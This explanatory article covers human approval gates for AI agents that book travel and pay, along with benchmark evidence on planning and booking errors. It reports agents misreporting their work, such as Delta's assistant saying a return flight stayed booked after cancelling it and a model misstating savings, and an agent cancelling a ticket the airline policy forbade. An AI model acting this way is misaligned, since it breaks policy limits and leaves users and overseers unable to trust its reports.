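# Human approval of bookings and payments made by AI agents

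## What an approval gate is and where it sits in a booking

An approval gate is a point in an automated task where the software stops until a person accepts or rejects its next action. AI agents that book travel, fill calendars and pay for things on someone's behalf often have such a gate just before payment. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions through tools or a web browser as well as producing text. A chatbot counts as an agent in this sense if it fills in a hotel's reservation form, but not if it only recommends the hotel.

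An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that the model writes and another program carries out. Each contains a function name, such as "create order", and the values for that function, such as the flight and the passenger's name and date of birth. Most tool calls in a booking only read information. A few are committing actions, which have an outside effect that is costly or impossible to undo, such as paying for a non-refundable fare.

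*Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, demonstrates an approval gate in an agent that handles leave requests. The agent looks up an employee's remaining days automatically. Booking, changing or cancelling leave alters a database, so the agent first passes the function and its values to the application, which displays them with Confirm and Reject buttons. Nothing happens until the employee presses one. In a more elaborate version, the employee can edit the values in a form, and the application submits them instead of the agent. The agent doesn't check the edited values, so if an employee changes three days to a hundred after the agent has checked the leave balance, only the application can still refuse the request.

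Suppose that on a Thursday a user asks an agent for a return flight from Boston to Chicago and two hotel nights, for a meeting on a Tuesday twelve days away. The trip must cost less than $900 in total, and the user wants an entry in the calendar. The agent finds a flight out on Monday and back on Wednesday for $430 and a room at $210 a night, for a total of $850.

### What consumer agents may book in 2026

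CNA Luxury's *What Is agentic AI*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times article, reported that consumer AI agents could not yet make bookings independently. It also cited a survey by the trade publication Skift in which 2 per cent of travellers were ready to let AI book or change plans on its own after some guidance. The products have since advanced, but the companies still leave the last step to the user or ask for approval before taking it.

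OpenAI currently offers a cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, which the agent operates on a remote computer for subscribers to most paid plans. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says the agent asks for confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial or legal commitment, such as confirming a booking or making a payment. Permission to visit a website doesn't cover these actions, so the agent still asks before buying a ticket on an airline site the user has allowed. Some websites block automated browsers, and the user may have to complete the final step by hand. The desktop app also requires confirmation for purchases and for sharing personal information, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*. Hospitality Today's *OpenAI scales back in-ChatGPT shopping plans* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had cut back direct product purchases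 inside the chat window and would send buyers to outside sites to pay.

Google announced hotel booking inside AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, in *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search* (Byers, 2026), and the rollout began in the United States in August. The user picks the room, reviews the cancellation policy and pays through Google Pay, and the hotel or booking platform remains the seller. For flights, AI Mode finds the fares, but the user buys the ticket from the airline or a booking site. Google had also extended restaurant booking to Canada in April (*Booking restaurants in Canada just got easier with AI*, 2026). For goods, PayPal describes a purchase inside the AI search service Perplexity in which the buyer selects the item and confirms with a login or passkey.

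For the Chicago trip, ChatGPT's browser could take both bookings as far as the payment page, if the sites let it in, and ask for approval there. With Google, the user performs the committing action, so the agent doesn't need to ask.

### From search to confirmation

Searching commits neither the user nor the airline to anything, since the agent only sends dates and airports and gets back offers. Selection is nearly as harmless, but hotel search results can leave out cancellation fees. According to Booking.com's *Orders FAQs*, a search through its interface for outside developers returns the type of cancellation policy and the deadline for free cancellation. The fees for partly refundable rooms appear only at the next step, a preview that gives the final price and terms along with a token that stays valid for 15 minutes. An agent that seeks approval based only on search results therefore cannot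 tell the user what cancelling such a room would cost.

Some fares can be held before they are paid for. *Holding Orders and Paying Later* describes how this works at Duffel, whose interface lets other software book flights. The agent creates an order without payment, and the airline keeps the space until a deadline. If nobody pays by then, the airline releases the space, so nobody has to cancel the hold. Only some holds guarantee the price. Without a guarantee, the $430 fare could be $490 by the time the user answers, which would take the trip to $910. Trying to pay the old price then fails with an error, as does trying to pay after the airline has changed the schedule. Duffel gives the example of an employee who needs a hold while a manager decides whether to approve a business trip, which is an approval gate that doesn't involve AI.

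Payment is the action that commits the customer to the booking. For a US flight, it may stay reversible for a day, depending on when and where the agent buys. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Refunds*, an airline must let the customer either cancel within 24 hours for a full refund or hold the fare for 24 hours without paying, if the purchase is made at least seven days before departure. The rule covers the Chicago flight, which leaves eleven days after the request, but it would not cover the flight if the meeting were on the coming Tuesday.

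Several details of that rule matter more for an agent than they would for a person at a keyboard:

- It does not extend to tickets from travel agents or online travel agencies, which may offer the same terms but need not. The same seat at the same fare can come with a free day to cancel on the airline's website and without one at a reseller, and the agent may be the one choosing between them.
- An airline need not offer both the hold and the refund. Where it offers the hold, an agent that pays at once may give up the day's grace.
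- The clock starts early. The regulation, in the eCFR's *§ 259.5 Customer Service Plan*, counts the 24 hours from the reservation, so hours spent on hold use them up.

After that window, the fare's conditions apply. The sample order in Duffel's *Orders*, which uses dummy figures, allows a refund before departure with a £100 penalty on a booking that cost £90.80. An agent that checked only whether the fare permits refunds could wrongly conclude that the traveller would get money back. On a non-refundable ticket, a traveller who decides not to go gets nothing back if the flight operates as scheduled. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Buying a Ticket*, airlines do not have to change a date or correct a misspelled name for free, and a refund and a new booking can be cheaper than paying for the change. After full payment, an airline may not raise the price except for a government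 tax or fee that the buyer agreed to in advance.

Ticketing is a separate step that comes next. Duffel tells developers to verify a purchase that began as a hold by retrieving the order again and checking that it no longer awaits payment and that the airline has issued documents for it. The booking record is the entry in the airline's own system, usually under a six-character reference that the traveller uses to check in. Duffel tells its customers that "Airlines are always the source of truth for orders" and stamps its own copies with the time they were last synchronised. An agent's message that the flight is booked is less direct evidence than Duffel's copy.

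The hotel has its own record and terms. A flexible room costs nothing to cancel before the deadline. For a partly refundable room, *Orders FAQs* lists half the total price or the first night as typical fees, either of which comes to $210 for this stay. A guest who never arrives owes the full price. Booking.com's system may also cancel a confirmed order later for suspected fraud or if the guest does not replace an invalid card in time. The user can delete the calendar entry at no cost, but any colleagues the agent invited will already have received the invitation.

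The order of these steps matters as much as their terms. Suppose the agent pays for the flight first and the room then goes up to $240 a night. The trip would cost $910, and the user would have to exceed the budget or cancel the flight. If the agent holds the flight, previews the hotel and asks once about both, the user can still refuse everything for free. This works only if the fare allows holds and the user answers within the hotel's 15 minutes.

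### Approving, watching and reviewing afterwards

Even a simple trip may take dozens of tool calls, and few people who delegate it would want to approve every one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges this problem for agents in general. It recommends monitoring, batch review and human decisions at defined points, which developers and deployers should match to the risk and reversibility of the action.

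The literature calls a person who must approve an action before it happens "in the loop", and a person who watches the agent and can interrupt it "on the loop". The names for someone who reviews the results afterwards vary. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "over the loop" for a person who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, while *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) treats periodic review as on-the-loop oversight with a delay. OpenAI's earlier product, since withdrawn, combined approval with watching. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes how it asked for confirmation before high-impact actions, let the user interrupt at any time, and required the user to supervise on certain sites.

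*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* follows a taxonomy by Baum and Laux in which a person in the loop is a necessary part of the process, while a person on the loop stands outside it and can correct it. A user who must approve a booking is in the loop, and a user who only watches the agent is on the loop. If the user falls asleep, the agent still books a trip the user was only watching, but not one that needs approval.

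Baum and Laux also argue that only the on-the-loop role counts as oversight in the normative sense. Other researchers count approval too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that agents that ask for approval blur the line between user and overseer. Much of this disagreement is about terminology, but it also raises a practical problem. The person pressing Confirm on the Chicago flight wants to go to Chicago and be done with the booking, which makes them poorly suited to checking it.

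Each position has a drawback. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes approval as the strongest control, but a slow one that turns into rubber-stamping when requests pile up, a problem related to automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes. Watching depends on vigilance, which fades. The value of a later review depends on the stage of the booking. A user who reads the airline's email the same evening may still be able to cancel for free, but an accounts department that reviews the trip at the end of the month can only learn from it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) applies a similar test to agents that ask too late, treating a question that comes after the irreversible action as notification rather than control.

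### Why a gate stops one failure and misses another

The Chicago trip can go wrong in three ways. The plan may be bad, for instance if the agent chooses a flight that lands at noon on Tuesday for a meeting at ten that morning. The agent may also carry out a good plan wrongly, for instance by settling on the right Monday and then clicking the Monday a week later in the airline's date picker. AWS lists the technical forms of this error as using the wrong tool or using the right tool with wrong values. Finally, the agent may do something the user never asked for, which is called overreach, such as buying the trip when the user only wanted to know the price.

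For a gate to stop any of these, the agent has to pause at the relevant action, the request has to show what is wrong, and the person has to notice and refuse. The chance of stopping an error is roughly the product of the three:

P(stopped) = P(agent pauses) × P(error is visible, if it pauses) × P(person refuses, if it is visible)

With invented values of 95, 80 and 70 per cent for its three parts, the gate stops 53 per cent of errors, though no part looks especially weak. Which part is weakest depends on the kind of failure.

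An approval gate usually does pause a bad plan, because the plan ends in a purchase, but the user often can't tell from the request that the plan is bad. A request to approve $430 to the airline can be accurate without showing that the plane lands two hours after the meeting starts. To notice this, the user would need to see the arrival time and compare it with the calendar.

Whether a user can catch an execution error depends on where the gate sits. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the low-level values, and a person who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. If the user approves "fly out Monday, return Wednesday" before the agent opens the date picker, that approval cannot catch a wrong date the agent selects later. A gate at the payment step can show the wrong date if the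 approval request takes its dates from the actual order and not from the agent's summary of the plan.

Overreach is in one respect the easiest to catch, because a user who only wanted a price will usually recognise an unexpected request to pay. But the agent asks only about actions that its rules mark as needing approval. Small additions to a purchase that the user did want are harder to catch, such as a $35 seat selection on the Chicago flight. According to the US Department of Transportation, US rules forbid airlines and ticket agents to preselect such extras and require the customer to agree by an affirmative act such as ticking a box. An agent that fills in the form can tick that box. The trip then costs $885, which is still under the limit, and a user who sees only the total in the approval request has little reason to object.

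An approval gate can't catch failures that happen after the booking is submitted. For example, the payment may go through without the airline issuing a ticket, or a hotel order may lapse because of a card problem even though the agent has already reported success. The user approved the right trip in these cases, and only checking the booking record will show that it wasn't booked.

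## How often automated travel plans and schedules are wrong

The number of errors that reach an approval gate depends on how often agents plan badly. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In a typical travel benchmark, an agent receives a request in plain language, looks up flights and hotels in a database and submits an itinerary. The agent doesn't book anything, so the scores exclude booking errors.

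### How a benchmark scores an itinerary

Many researchers test their systems on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of 1,225 requests that Xie and colleagues published in 2024. *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) counts 13 constraints in it. Five are hard constraints, which come from the request, such as the budget or a rule about the room. The other eight are commonsense constraints, which a traveller would rarely state, such as a route that makes geographical sense. For the Chicago trip, the $900 limit and the Tuesday meeting are hard constraints, while the need for a hotel in Chicago that covers the nights between the two flights is common sense.

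A program checks each plan and computes several rates. The delivery rate is the share of plans that arrive in a usable format, regardless of quality. The pass rate per constraint is the share of individual checks that succeed across all plans. The final pass rate is the share of plans that satisfy every constraint. This last rate matters most to travellers, because a plan with a cheap flight and a good hotel is still useless if the dates are wrong.

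An agent can do well on single constraints and still have a poor final pass rate. Suppose it meets each of 13 constraints 97 per cent of the time, and that failing one makes it neither more nor less likely to fail another. The share of plans that meet all 13 is then:

0.97¹³ ≈ 0.67

A third of the plans contain at least one error. If the agent met each constraint 90 per cent of the time, only 25 per cent of its plans would meet them all. For 95 per cent of its plans to do so, it would have to meet each constraint 99.6 per cent of the time.

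The system that Bui and colleagues built passed 94.62 per cent of the individual commonsense checks, but only 67.00 per cent of its plans passed all eight. That is close to the 64 per cent expected if errors were independent.

*WorldTravel* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met about 78 per cent of the hard constraints in its benchmark. Even if every task had only six hard constraints, the benchmark's minimum, independent errors would leave just 23 per cent of plans free of errors. The actual figure was 33 per cent. The errors were concentrated in fewer plans because some tasks are harder than others and one wrong entry time can break several constraints in the same plan. Multiplying the success rates for individual constraints therefore gives only a rough estimate of the share of correct plans, and that estimate can be too low.

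### Scores from 2024 to 2026

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a final pass rate of 0.6 per cent on TravelPlanner for the original agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. Bui and colleagues list 35.00 per cent for ATLAS, a later system of several cooperating agents that uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their own system reached 52.65 per cent on the 1,000 test requests with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that they trained on 45 other requests.

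*State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) reports pass rates of 65.6 per cent with GPT-4o and 61.7 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the newest model in either paper. These scores seem to come from TravelPlanner's smaller validation set, where ATLAS also does better (44.4 per cent), so they aren't strictly comparable with the 52.65 per cent. In all of these systems, the software around the model matters at least as much as the model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, passed only 7.2 per cent of the time in a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls.

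Newer benchmarks set other kinds of task:

- Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TravelEval*, asked seven models to plan trips among ten Chinese cities. They then simulated each plan with real road distances and estimated queues.
- Qi and colleagues ran 15 agents on an invented but consistent database of 375 cities. Each of their 533 solvable tasks has a reference plan that gets full marks, so an agent's failure can't be due to an impossible request.
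- Wang and colleagues gave ten models tasks in five European cities, where fixed entry times often leave only one workable schedule.
- Qin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *COMPASS*, had agents plan visits to US national parks in conversation with a simulated user. They compared each result with every feasible plan in the database.

| Source | Tasks | Newest model tested | Result | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
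| Bui and colleagues, on TravelPlanner | 1,000 | Qwen3-8B | 52.65% meet every constraint | Going over budget |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,150 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, plus a preliminary run with Claude 4.6 | 31.10% within budget for Sonnet 4.5 | Going over budget |
| Qi and colleagues | 800, of which 267 are impossible | GPT-5.6 | 46.2% of solvable tasks fully met | Missing unstated needs |
| Wang and colleagues | 150 | GPT-5.2 | 32.67% feasible from text, 19.33% from web pages | Missing fixed entry times |
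| Qin and colleagues | 281 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 70–90% feasible, 20–60% near the best available | Searching too little |

The percentages in the table measure different things, so they don't show which benchmarks are harder. They also lag behind the technology. GPT-5.6 is the newest model in any of these papers, and Qi and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's Claude models because access was blocked where they ran their experiments. GPT-5.6 did far better than the other models in their test. The runner-up, Kimi-K2.5, planned 17.1 per cent of the solvable trips correctly, and the median agent managed 6.6 per cent. Because models differ this much, a score from last year's model is a poor guide to how this year's will perform.

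None of the results comes from a consumer travel product. Chen and colleagues mention that access to commercial agent platforms is restricted. Most of the tasks are also harder than the Chicago trip. Every task in *TREK* requires flights, hotels, rental cars and attractions, and the trips in *WorldTravel* have more than 15 constraints on average. An agent that fails half of these tasks should fail less often on one return flight and two hotel nights, but the papers don't test anything that simple. The closest is the easiest level in *COMPASS*, where the agent only has to find a hotel, and most models did that relatively well.

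### Budgets, unstated needs and second-best plans

Going over budget is the most frequent failure on TravelPlanner. Bui and colleagues examined 200 failures and attributed 34 per cent to the budget and 23.5 per cent to repeated venues. (Elsewhere they put the budget's share at 45 per cent.) On five-day trips, an agent that planned the days in order was within budget 98 per cent of the time on the first day and 42 per cent on the fifth. They think the limit gets lost as search results pile up in the model's context. They may be right, but spending also adds up over a trip, so a plan is more likely to go over budget on the last day than on the first even without this problem.

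The models in Chen and colleagues' main test did even worse. GPT-4o, an older model than Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept to the budget most often, in 38.26 per cent of plans. More elaborate prompting did not consistently improve the results.

But these models had no tools and had to do the arithmetic themselves. In Chen and colleagues' preliminary run, Claude Code, an agent that can call tools, stayed within budget 57.03 per cent of the time. It did so 28 per cent of the time on the hardest requests, some of which set a deliberately tight budget.

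Overspending looks less serious in *TREK*, where the agents had search tools and the newest model. GPT-5.6 met the budget requirement in at least 86.7 per cent of tasks. Overspending is also comparatively easy for a person to catch if the approval request gives the total for the whole trip.

GPT-5.6 failed most often on needs that the traveller hadn't stated. Qi and colleagues describe travellers by type, such as "elderly travelers" or "with children", and link each type to a list of facilities. If a request mentions children, the agent must work out what a family needs and book places that offer it. GPT-5.6 failed to do this fully in 53.7 per cent of the tasks where it applied. Its next most common failure was leaving too little time to travel between places, at 13.3 per cent.

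The benchmark's list of needs may not match a particular traveller's, since two families may want different things from a hotel. A sensible assistant would ask, but the agents in this test could only search and submit a plan. The 46.2 per cent success rate therefore depends partly on how well an agent guesses what the researchers think a type of traveller wants. Even so, a user asked to approve the price of a hotel may not find out that it lacks a lift.

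The results are more encouraging for impossible trips. In 267 of the tasks, the requested flight or venue doesn't exist or the budget is too low for any plan, so an agent that doesn't decline gives the user a trip that can't be taken. GPT-5.6 declined and gave the right reason in 97.0 per cent of these tasks. Weaker models were much less reliable, and the worst did so in 23.2 per cent.

A plan can also satisfy every constraint and still be a poor choice. Qin and colleagues simulated users who asked for the best option by some measure, such as the lowest price or the largest number of wanted features. They listed every feasible plan in the database and checked whether the agent's choice ranked in the best 5 or 10 per cent. Most of the agent's choices were feasible, but far fewer ranked that high.

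This happened because the agents didn't look at enough options. Tool errors don't explain it, since the Claude 4.6 models made them in about half a per cent of their calls or fewer. In one case study, a user wanted the cheapest five-day trip from New York to Yellowstone at any time in August. GPT-5 sampled dates across the month and favoured midweek departures, which were cheaper on average. Claude Sonnet 4 tried only two dates without giving a reason, and then booked hotel nights that didn't match the flight.

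Agents did worse when a simulated user revealed the requirements gradually. Some simulated users were suspicious and told the agent to double-check its answer, but this made no significant difference for any model. A person who responds to an approval request with "are you sure?" may therefore gain very little.

When users are asked to approve a plan, it is particularly hard for them to notice that a better one was available. If the agent missed a cheaper, equally good Chicago flight at $310, the user can't find that out without repeating the search.

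### Schedules and calendars

NATURAL PLAN, a 2024 benchmark, has 3,600 problems in trip planning, meeting planning and calendar scheduling. It provides the necessary information in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to search, and counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. Qi and colleagues cite its finding that every model scored below 5 per cent on trips through ten cities. The result covers only long trips and older models, so it doesn't show how well current agents schedule meetings in a calendar.

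*WorldTravel* offers better evidence, because all of its hard constraints concern time. Each activity must start at a slot that is still free, fall within opening hours and last long enough. Between two activities, the agent must leave a sufficient gap:

next start ≥ previous finish + travel time + arrival buffer

Wang and colleagues tested AI models on 150 scheduling tasks. GPT-5.2 produced feasible schedules for 32.67 per cent of them, and Claude Opus 4.5, the next best model, did so for 21.33 per cent. Five people with graduate-level education attempted 30 of the tasks, and 77.86 per cent of their schedules were feasible.

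The models had most trouble with entry slots and opening hours, meeting these constraints 27 per cent of the time on average, compared with 42 per cent for minimum durations and 40 per cent for the gaps between activities. In one typical failure, the model scheduled a guided tour for the morning when it ran only at 14:00, 16:00 and 17:00.

When the agents had to read times from screenshots of booking pages instead of text, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 32.67 to 19.33 per cent. An agent that works through a browser faces this harder version of the task, including pages that show a slot as sold out.

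Finding the information is only part of the difficulty. Wang and colleagues gave the models a structured list of every opening time, free slot and travel time for 30 tightly constrained tasks. GPT-5.2 produced a feasible schedule for 36.67 per cent of the tasks, the same share as without the list. With only 30 tasks, one schedule changes the rate by more than three percentage points, so the test could have missed a small benefit.

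Across all models, the share of feasible schedules fell from 36.3 per cent for tasks with six or seven hard constraints to 18.3 per cent with eight or nine and 3.4 per cent with ten or eleven. GPT-5.2 did best with ten or eleven, at 13.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to a limit on planning capacity at around ten constraints. Some decline would happen anyway because each added constraint is another chance to fail, but that alone would not produce such a steep drop between nine constraints and ten.

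Most real calendars are easier to schedule in than the test calendars, because Wang and colleagues deliberately blocked time slots so that many tasks had only one solution. A user with a half-empty week can meet a colleague at any of a dozen times. But the test tasks don't involve anyone else's calendar, and each person invited to a meeting adds at least one constraint. Putting the Chicago trip into the user's own calendar is one of the easier tasks, while finding an hour that suits eight people in three offices is much closer to the tasks the models failed.

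### Handing the constraints to a program

When a language model writes an itinerary directly, nothing forces the result to obey the budget or the dates. In another approach, the model only translates the request into formal constraints. A solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints, then finds the plan. For the Chicago trip, the constraints might include:

- return fare + 2 × nightly room rate ≤ 900
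- outbound arrival + transfer time ≤ start of the meeting
- return departure ≥ end of the meeting + transfer time
- hotel check-in date = outbound arrival date

The solver picks a flight and a room from the search results that satisfy all four constraints, or it reports that no combination does. It still applies the budget when planning the fifth day. Qi and colleagues note that solver-backed systems have scored well above the original agent on TravelPlanner.

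The weak point is the translation of the user's request into constraints. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* that solvers need precise and complete constraints, which models don't always extract accurately from ordinary language. Even when the translation is correct, users may have to revise their request several times before a solution exists. If the model leaves out the second constraint in the list above, the solver can return a flight that lands two hours after the meeting begins. That plan would satisfy every constraint the solver received, and a message that all constraints are met could make the user less likely to check it.

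Several of the papers test systems in which ordinary code enforces some of the constraints and a model makes the remaining choices. Jeong and colleagues' agent states what should be true after each step and checks it before continuing. At each step, the agent also sees only options that fit the budget and the other hard constraints. With this arrangement, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score on TravelPlanner rose from 7.2 to 61.7 per cent.

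The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of Jeong and colleagues' method, since the simple agent had to find the valid options by itself. They acknowledge that the filtering does part of the checking on this benchmark. For someone who wants a correct itinerary, though, it doesn't matter which part of the software made it correct.

Bui and colleagues tested a smaller intervention. Their system plans the days of a trip in parallel, while a separate program tracks the total cost and the venues already used. The program rejects any choice that would break the budget or repeat a venue, and the model has to choose again. Without this program, the final pass rate on the validation set fell from 52.78 to 43.2 per cent.

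Conventional programs can also write the whole plan. Chen and colleagues built two as baselines for their language models. One put the budget first and met it in 92.17 per cent of cases. The other could overspend moderately to include better attractions. It met the budget in 62.73 per cent of cases, but its plans scored higher on the benchmark's measures of traveller experience.

Writing code also helps a model avoid second-best plans. When Qin and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.6 write scripts that called the search tools, the share of its plans that ranked among the best 10 per cent rose from 57 to 66 per cent. A script can check every date in August, which the model rarely did without one.

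Code can't enforce a constraint that nobody has written down. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 93.8 per cent of Jeong and colleagues' plans satisfied all the hard constraints, but only 61.7 per cent satisfied all the commonsense ones. The final pass rate was also 61.7 per cent, so every plan that failed had broken at least one commonsense constraint. An agent built this way would rarely ask its user to approve a trip that is over budget, and its bad plans would more often have a fault that the user never thought to rule out.

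## How bookings go wrong when the agent carries them out

After choosing the right flight and hotel, an agent still has to book them. It enters names and dates, accepts or declines extras, pays, and tells the user what happened. Errors at this stage add to the planning errors that the benchmarks measure.

### Wrong values, expired fares and unwanted extras

In the simplest error, the agent enters the wrong value in a field. AFAR, a travel magazine, gives the example of a ticket to LAN, the airport in Lansing, Michigan, for a traveller who wanted LAX in Los Angeles. Both codes are valid, so the airline's software has no basis for rejecting the order. On the Chicago trip, an agent could book a flight to Midway when the user wanted O'Hare, and the ticket would look normal.

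Some models make up values. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* describes a test run in which Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, began by trying to change a reservation the user had never mentioned, for a passenger called John Doe who wasn't in the data. The request was correctly formatted, so checking only the format would not have caught the error. Checking the agent's log isn't safe either, because it can record a different date from the one the agent selected.

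If a fare expires before the agent pays for it, the payment fails. This does no harm in itself, but the agent may then search again and buy the same seat at the new price. A user who approved $430 could end up with a $490 ticket.

An agent can buy extras the traveller doesn't want or leave out ones they need. If a booking page has travel insurance already selected, an agent that fills in the required fields and clicks Continue will buy the insurance. The US rule against preselected extras doesn't cover every site an agent may use. AFAR warns that an agent can also leave out a carry-on bag. The fare then looks cheaper in a comparison, and the traveller learns of the extra charge at the airport.

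### How a retry can book twice

Suppose the agent sends the order for the Chicago flight and the connection times out before it gets a reply. The agent can't tell whether the order never arrived or the airline issued the ticket and its reply was lost. If it sends the order again, the user may end up with two tickets, and if it gives up, the user may have a ticket without knowing it.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique code that identifies one purchase. (An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.) If the seller supports such keys, a retry works like this:

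1. The buyer's software creates a key and saves it before sending the order.
2. The seller issues the ticket and stores the result under that key, but the reply never arrives.
3. The software sends the same order again with the same key.
4. The seller's system finds the key and returns the original result without charging again.

A retry avoids a duplicate purchase only if it carries the same key as the original request. If the software around the model creates a new key for every tool call, the seller's system will treat the retry as a new purchase. The software should create one key per approved purchase and store it where a restarted agent can find it.

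An agent that clicks through a website usually can't attach an idempotency key, the identifier that lets a seller recognize a repeated payment request. After a time-out, the agent should check the user's account or email for a confirmation before paying again. A key also doesn't help if the agent gives up on one seller and buys from another, because the two sellers don't share records.

Agents recover well from ordinary technical failures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced faults in tool calls with a probability of 20 per cent. On the accompanying leaderboard, Princeton's *Benchmark*, 12 of 13 agents kept at least 95 per cent of their normal accuracy on airline tasks. But a call that clearly failed is easier to recover from than one that may have succeeded.

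In one of OpenRouter's test runs, GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, tried to pay for a flight with amounts that didn't add up to the price. The tool rejected the order with the same error every time, but the agent resubmitted it dozens of times until the run reached its limit of 200 steps. No booking went through, but if the orders had succeeded and the agent had still received error messages, it could have bought the flight dozens of times.

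### The Delta Concierge case

An agent can also report success when the booking record shows otherwise. View from the Wing (2026), a travel blog, describes such a case from August 2026 involving Delta Concierge, an AI assistant in Delta Air Lines' app. The assistant mostly answered questions at launch, but in 2026 Delta also let it cancel trips and offer rebooking.

A traveller had used frequent-flyer miles to book a return trip from New York to Los Angeles. By her account, she wanted to cancel only the outbound flight. The assistant told her it had done so and that "your LAX to JFK flight remains booked". On 3 August she posted that it had cancelled the flight home too. She wrote that customer service couldn't help and expected her to pay almost twice as much for a one-way ticket.

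The refund record supports the main part of her account. According to the blog, the copy she posted lists both flights and shows that Delta returned all 32,400 miles and the full $11.20 in taxes. That is hard to reconcile with the return flight still being booked. Her original request, which the blog doesn't quote, may have been ambiguous, but that wouldn't explain why the assistant's message doesn't match the refund record.

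The cause is less certain. The blogger points out that a return trip can be a single ticket with two coupons, one for each flight. Removing only the outbound flight may require Delta to exchange or reissue the ticket. The blogger infers that the assistant either asked to cancel the whole ticket or made a request that Delta's system processed that way. The assistant may then have described what the customer wanted without checking what Delta's system had done. This explanation is plausible, but the blogger is an outsider, and the blog includes no response from Delta.

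The blogger also thinks the higher price may have been correct, because a one-way ticket can cost more than a return. In that case, the assistant should have quoted the new price and asked for confirmation before refunding anything. The traveller would have needed to see that Delta was about to refund the entire ticket. Asking her to approve "cancel the outbound flight" would not have been enough, since that is what she wanted. Comparing the record with her request after the cancellation would have revealed the error but could not have restored the flight.

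The case doesn't show that AI makes this mistake more often than people do. The same blog recounts several cases in which human airline agents cancelled the wrong flights.

An agent can also make the right changes but report them wrongly. In another OpenRouter run, GPT-4o-mini correctly downgraded five business-class reservations to economy, then told the customer that this had saved $14,965 when the correct figure was $23,553.

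### Airline tasks and pass^k

The OpenRouter runs come from a version of τ-bench, a family of tests in which agents handle customer service. In the original *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays the customer while the agent follows a company's policy and uses its tools. In the airline tasks, agents look up, change and cancel bookings and issue refunds. A program then compares the final database with the one a correct agent would have produced.

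In one of OpenRouter's tests, a customer asks to cancel a basic economy ticket bought without insurance more than 24 hours earlier. The policy forbids this, so the agent should refuse. GPT-4o-mini refused in one run, but in another it cancelled the ticket and promised a $208 refund.

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure this kind of inconsistency. It is the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent makes n attempts at each task and succeeds in c of them, the estimate is:

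pass^k = average over all tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task, its pass^2 for that task is 15/28, or 54 per cent. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is a much easier standard to meet.

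Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of success at each attempt at every task. Over eight independent attempts, its pass^8 is:

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

Another agent might always succeed at nine tasks out of ten and always fail at the tenth. It would also average 90 per cent, but its pass^8 would be 90 per cent too.

A traveller rarely books the same trip eight times. For eight different trips picked at random from a large set, the consistent agent and the inconsistent one each have a 43 per cent chance of getting them all right. Consistency matters more to a company that handles many similar requests, because it can learn which ones the consistent agent gets wrong and give them to a person. The inconsistent agent may fail at a request it handled correctly the day before.

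Real agents fall between these extremes. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 25.5 per cent of a newer set of banking tasks at the first attempt and had a pass^4 of 9.3 per cent. If all tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, pass^4 would have been 0.4 per cent, so some tasks were evidently much easier for the model than others.

### What the airline scores show

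In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o passed about 35 per cent of the airline tasks. In November 2026, GPT-5.1 had the highest score on OpenRouter's leaderboard, at 80.0 per cent. Sierra says the best models routinely exceed 80 per cent on a single attempt. Scores from different versions of the tasks aren't strictly comparable, because researchers have corrected the tasks and may use different models to play the customer.

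GPT-5.1's lead on OpenRouter's leaderboard means little, because the top 39 entries are within five percentage points of one another and many scores vary by two or three points between runs. Many models score just under 80 per cent, which suggests that some of the remaining failures come from the test itself.

Rabanser and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 24 of the original test's 50 airline tasks. According to Princeton, some answer keys required agents to cancel flights that the policy prohibited them from canceling. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, incorporated corrections from outside researchers and companies. OpenRouter's scoring program can still fail an agent that reports a saving as "$23,552.50", because the program looks for "23553".

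Other features of the test make agents look better than they are. When the correct response is to refuse, an agent passes if it doesn't change the database, even if it would have refused any request. The airline policy requires agents to get the customer's explicit confirmation before changing a booking, but the program doesn't check whether they did, so an agent can pass without asking for approval.

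Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 tasks without known errors and ran each five times. On Princeton's leaderboard as of March 2026, the most accurate agent succeeded in 83.1 per cent of runs and had an outcome consistency of 0.77. Every consistency score on that page corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 26, so 0.77 probably means 20 tasks had the same outcome in all five runs.

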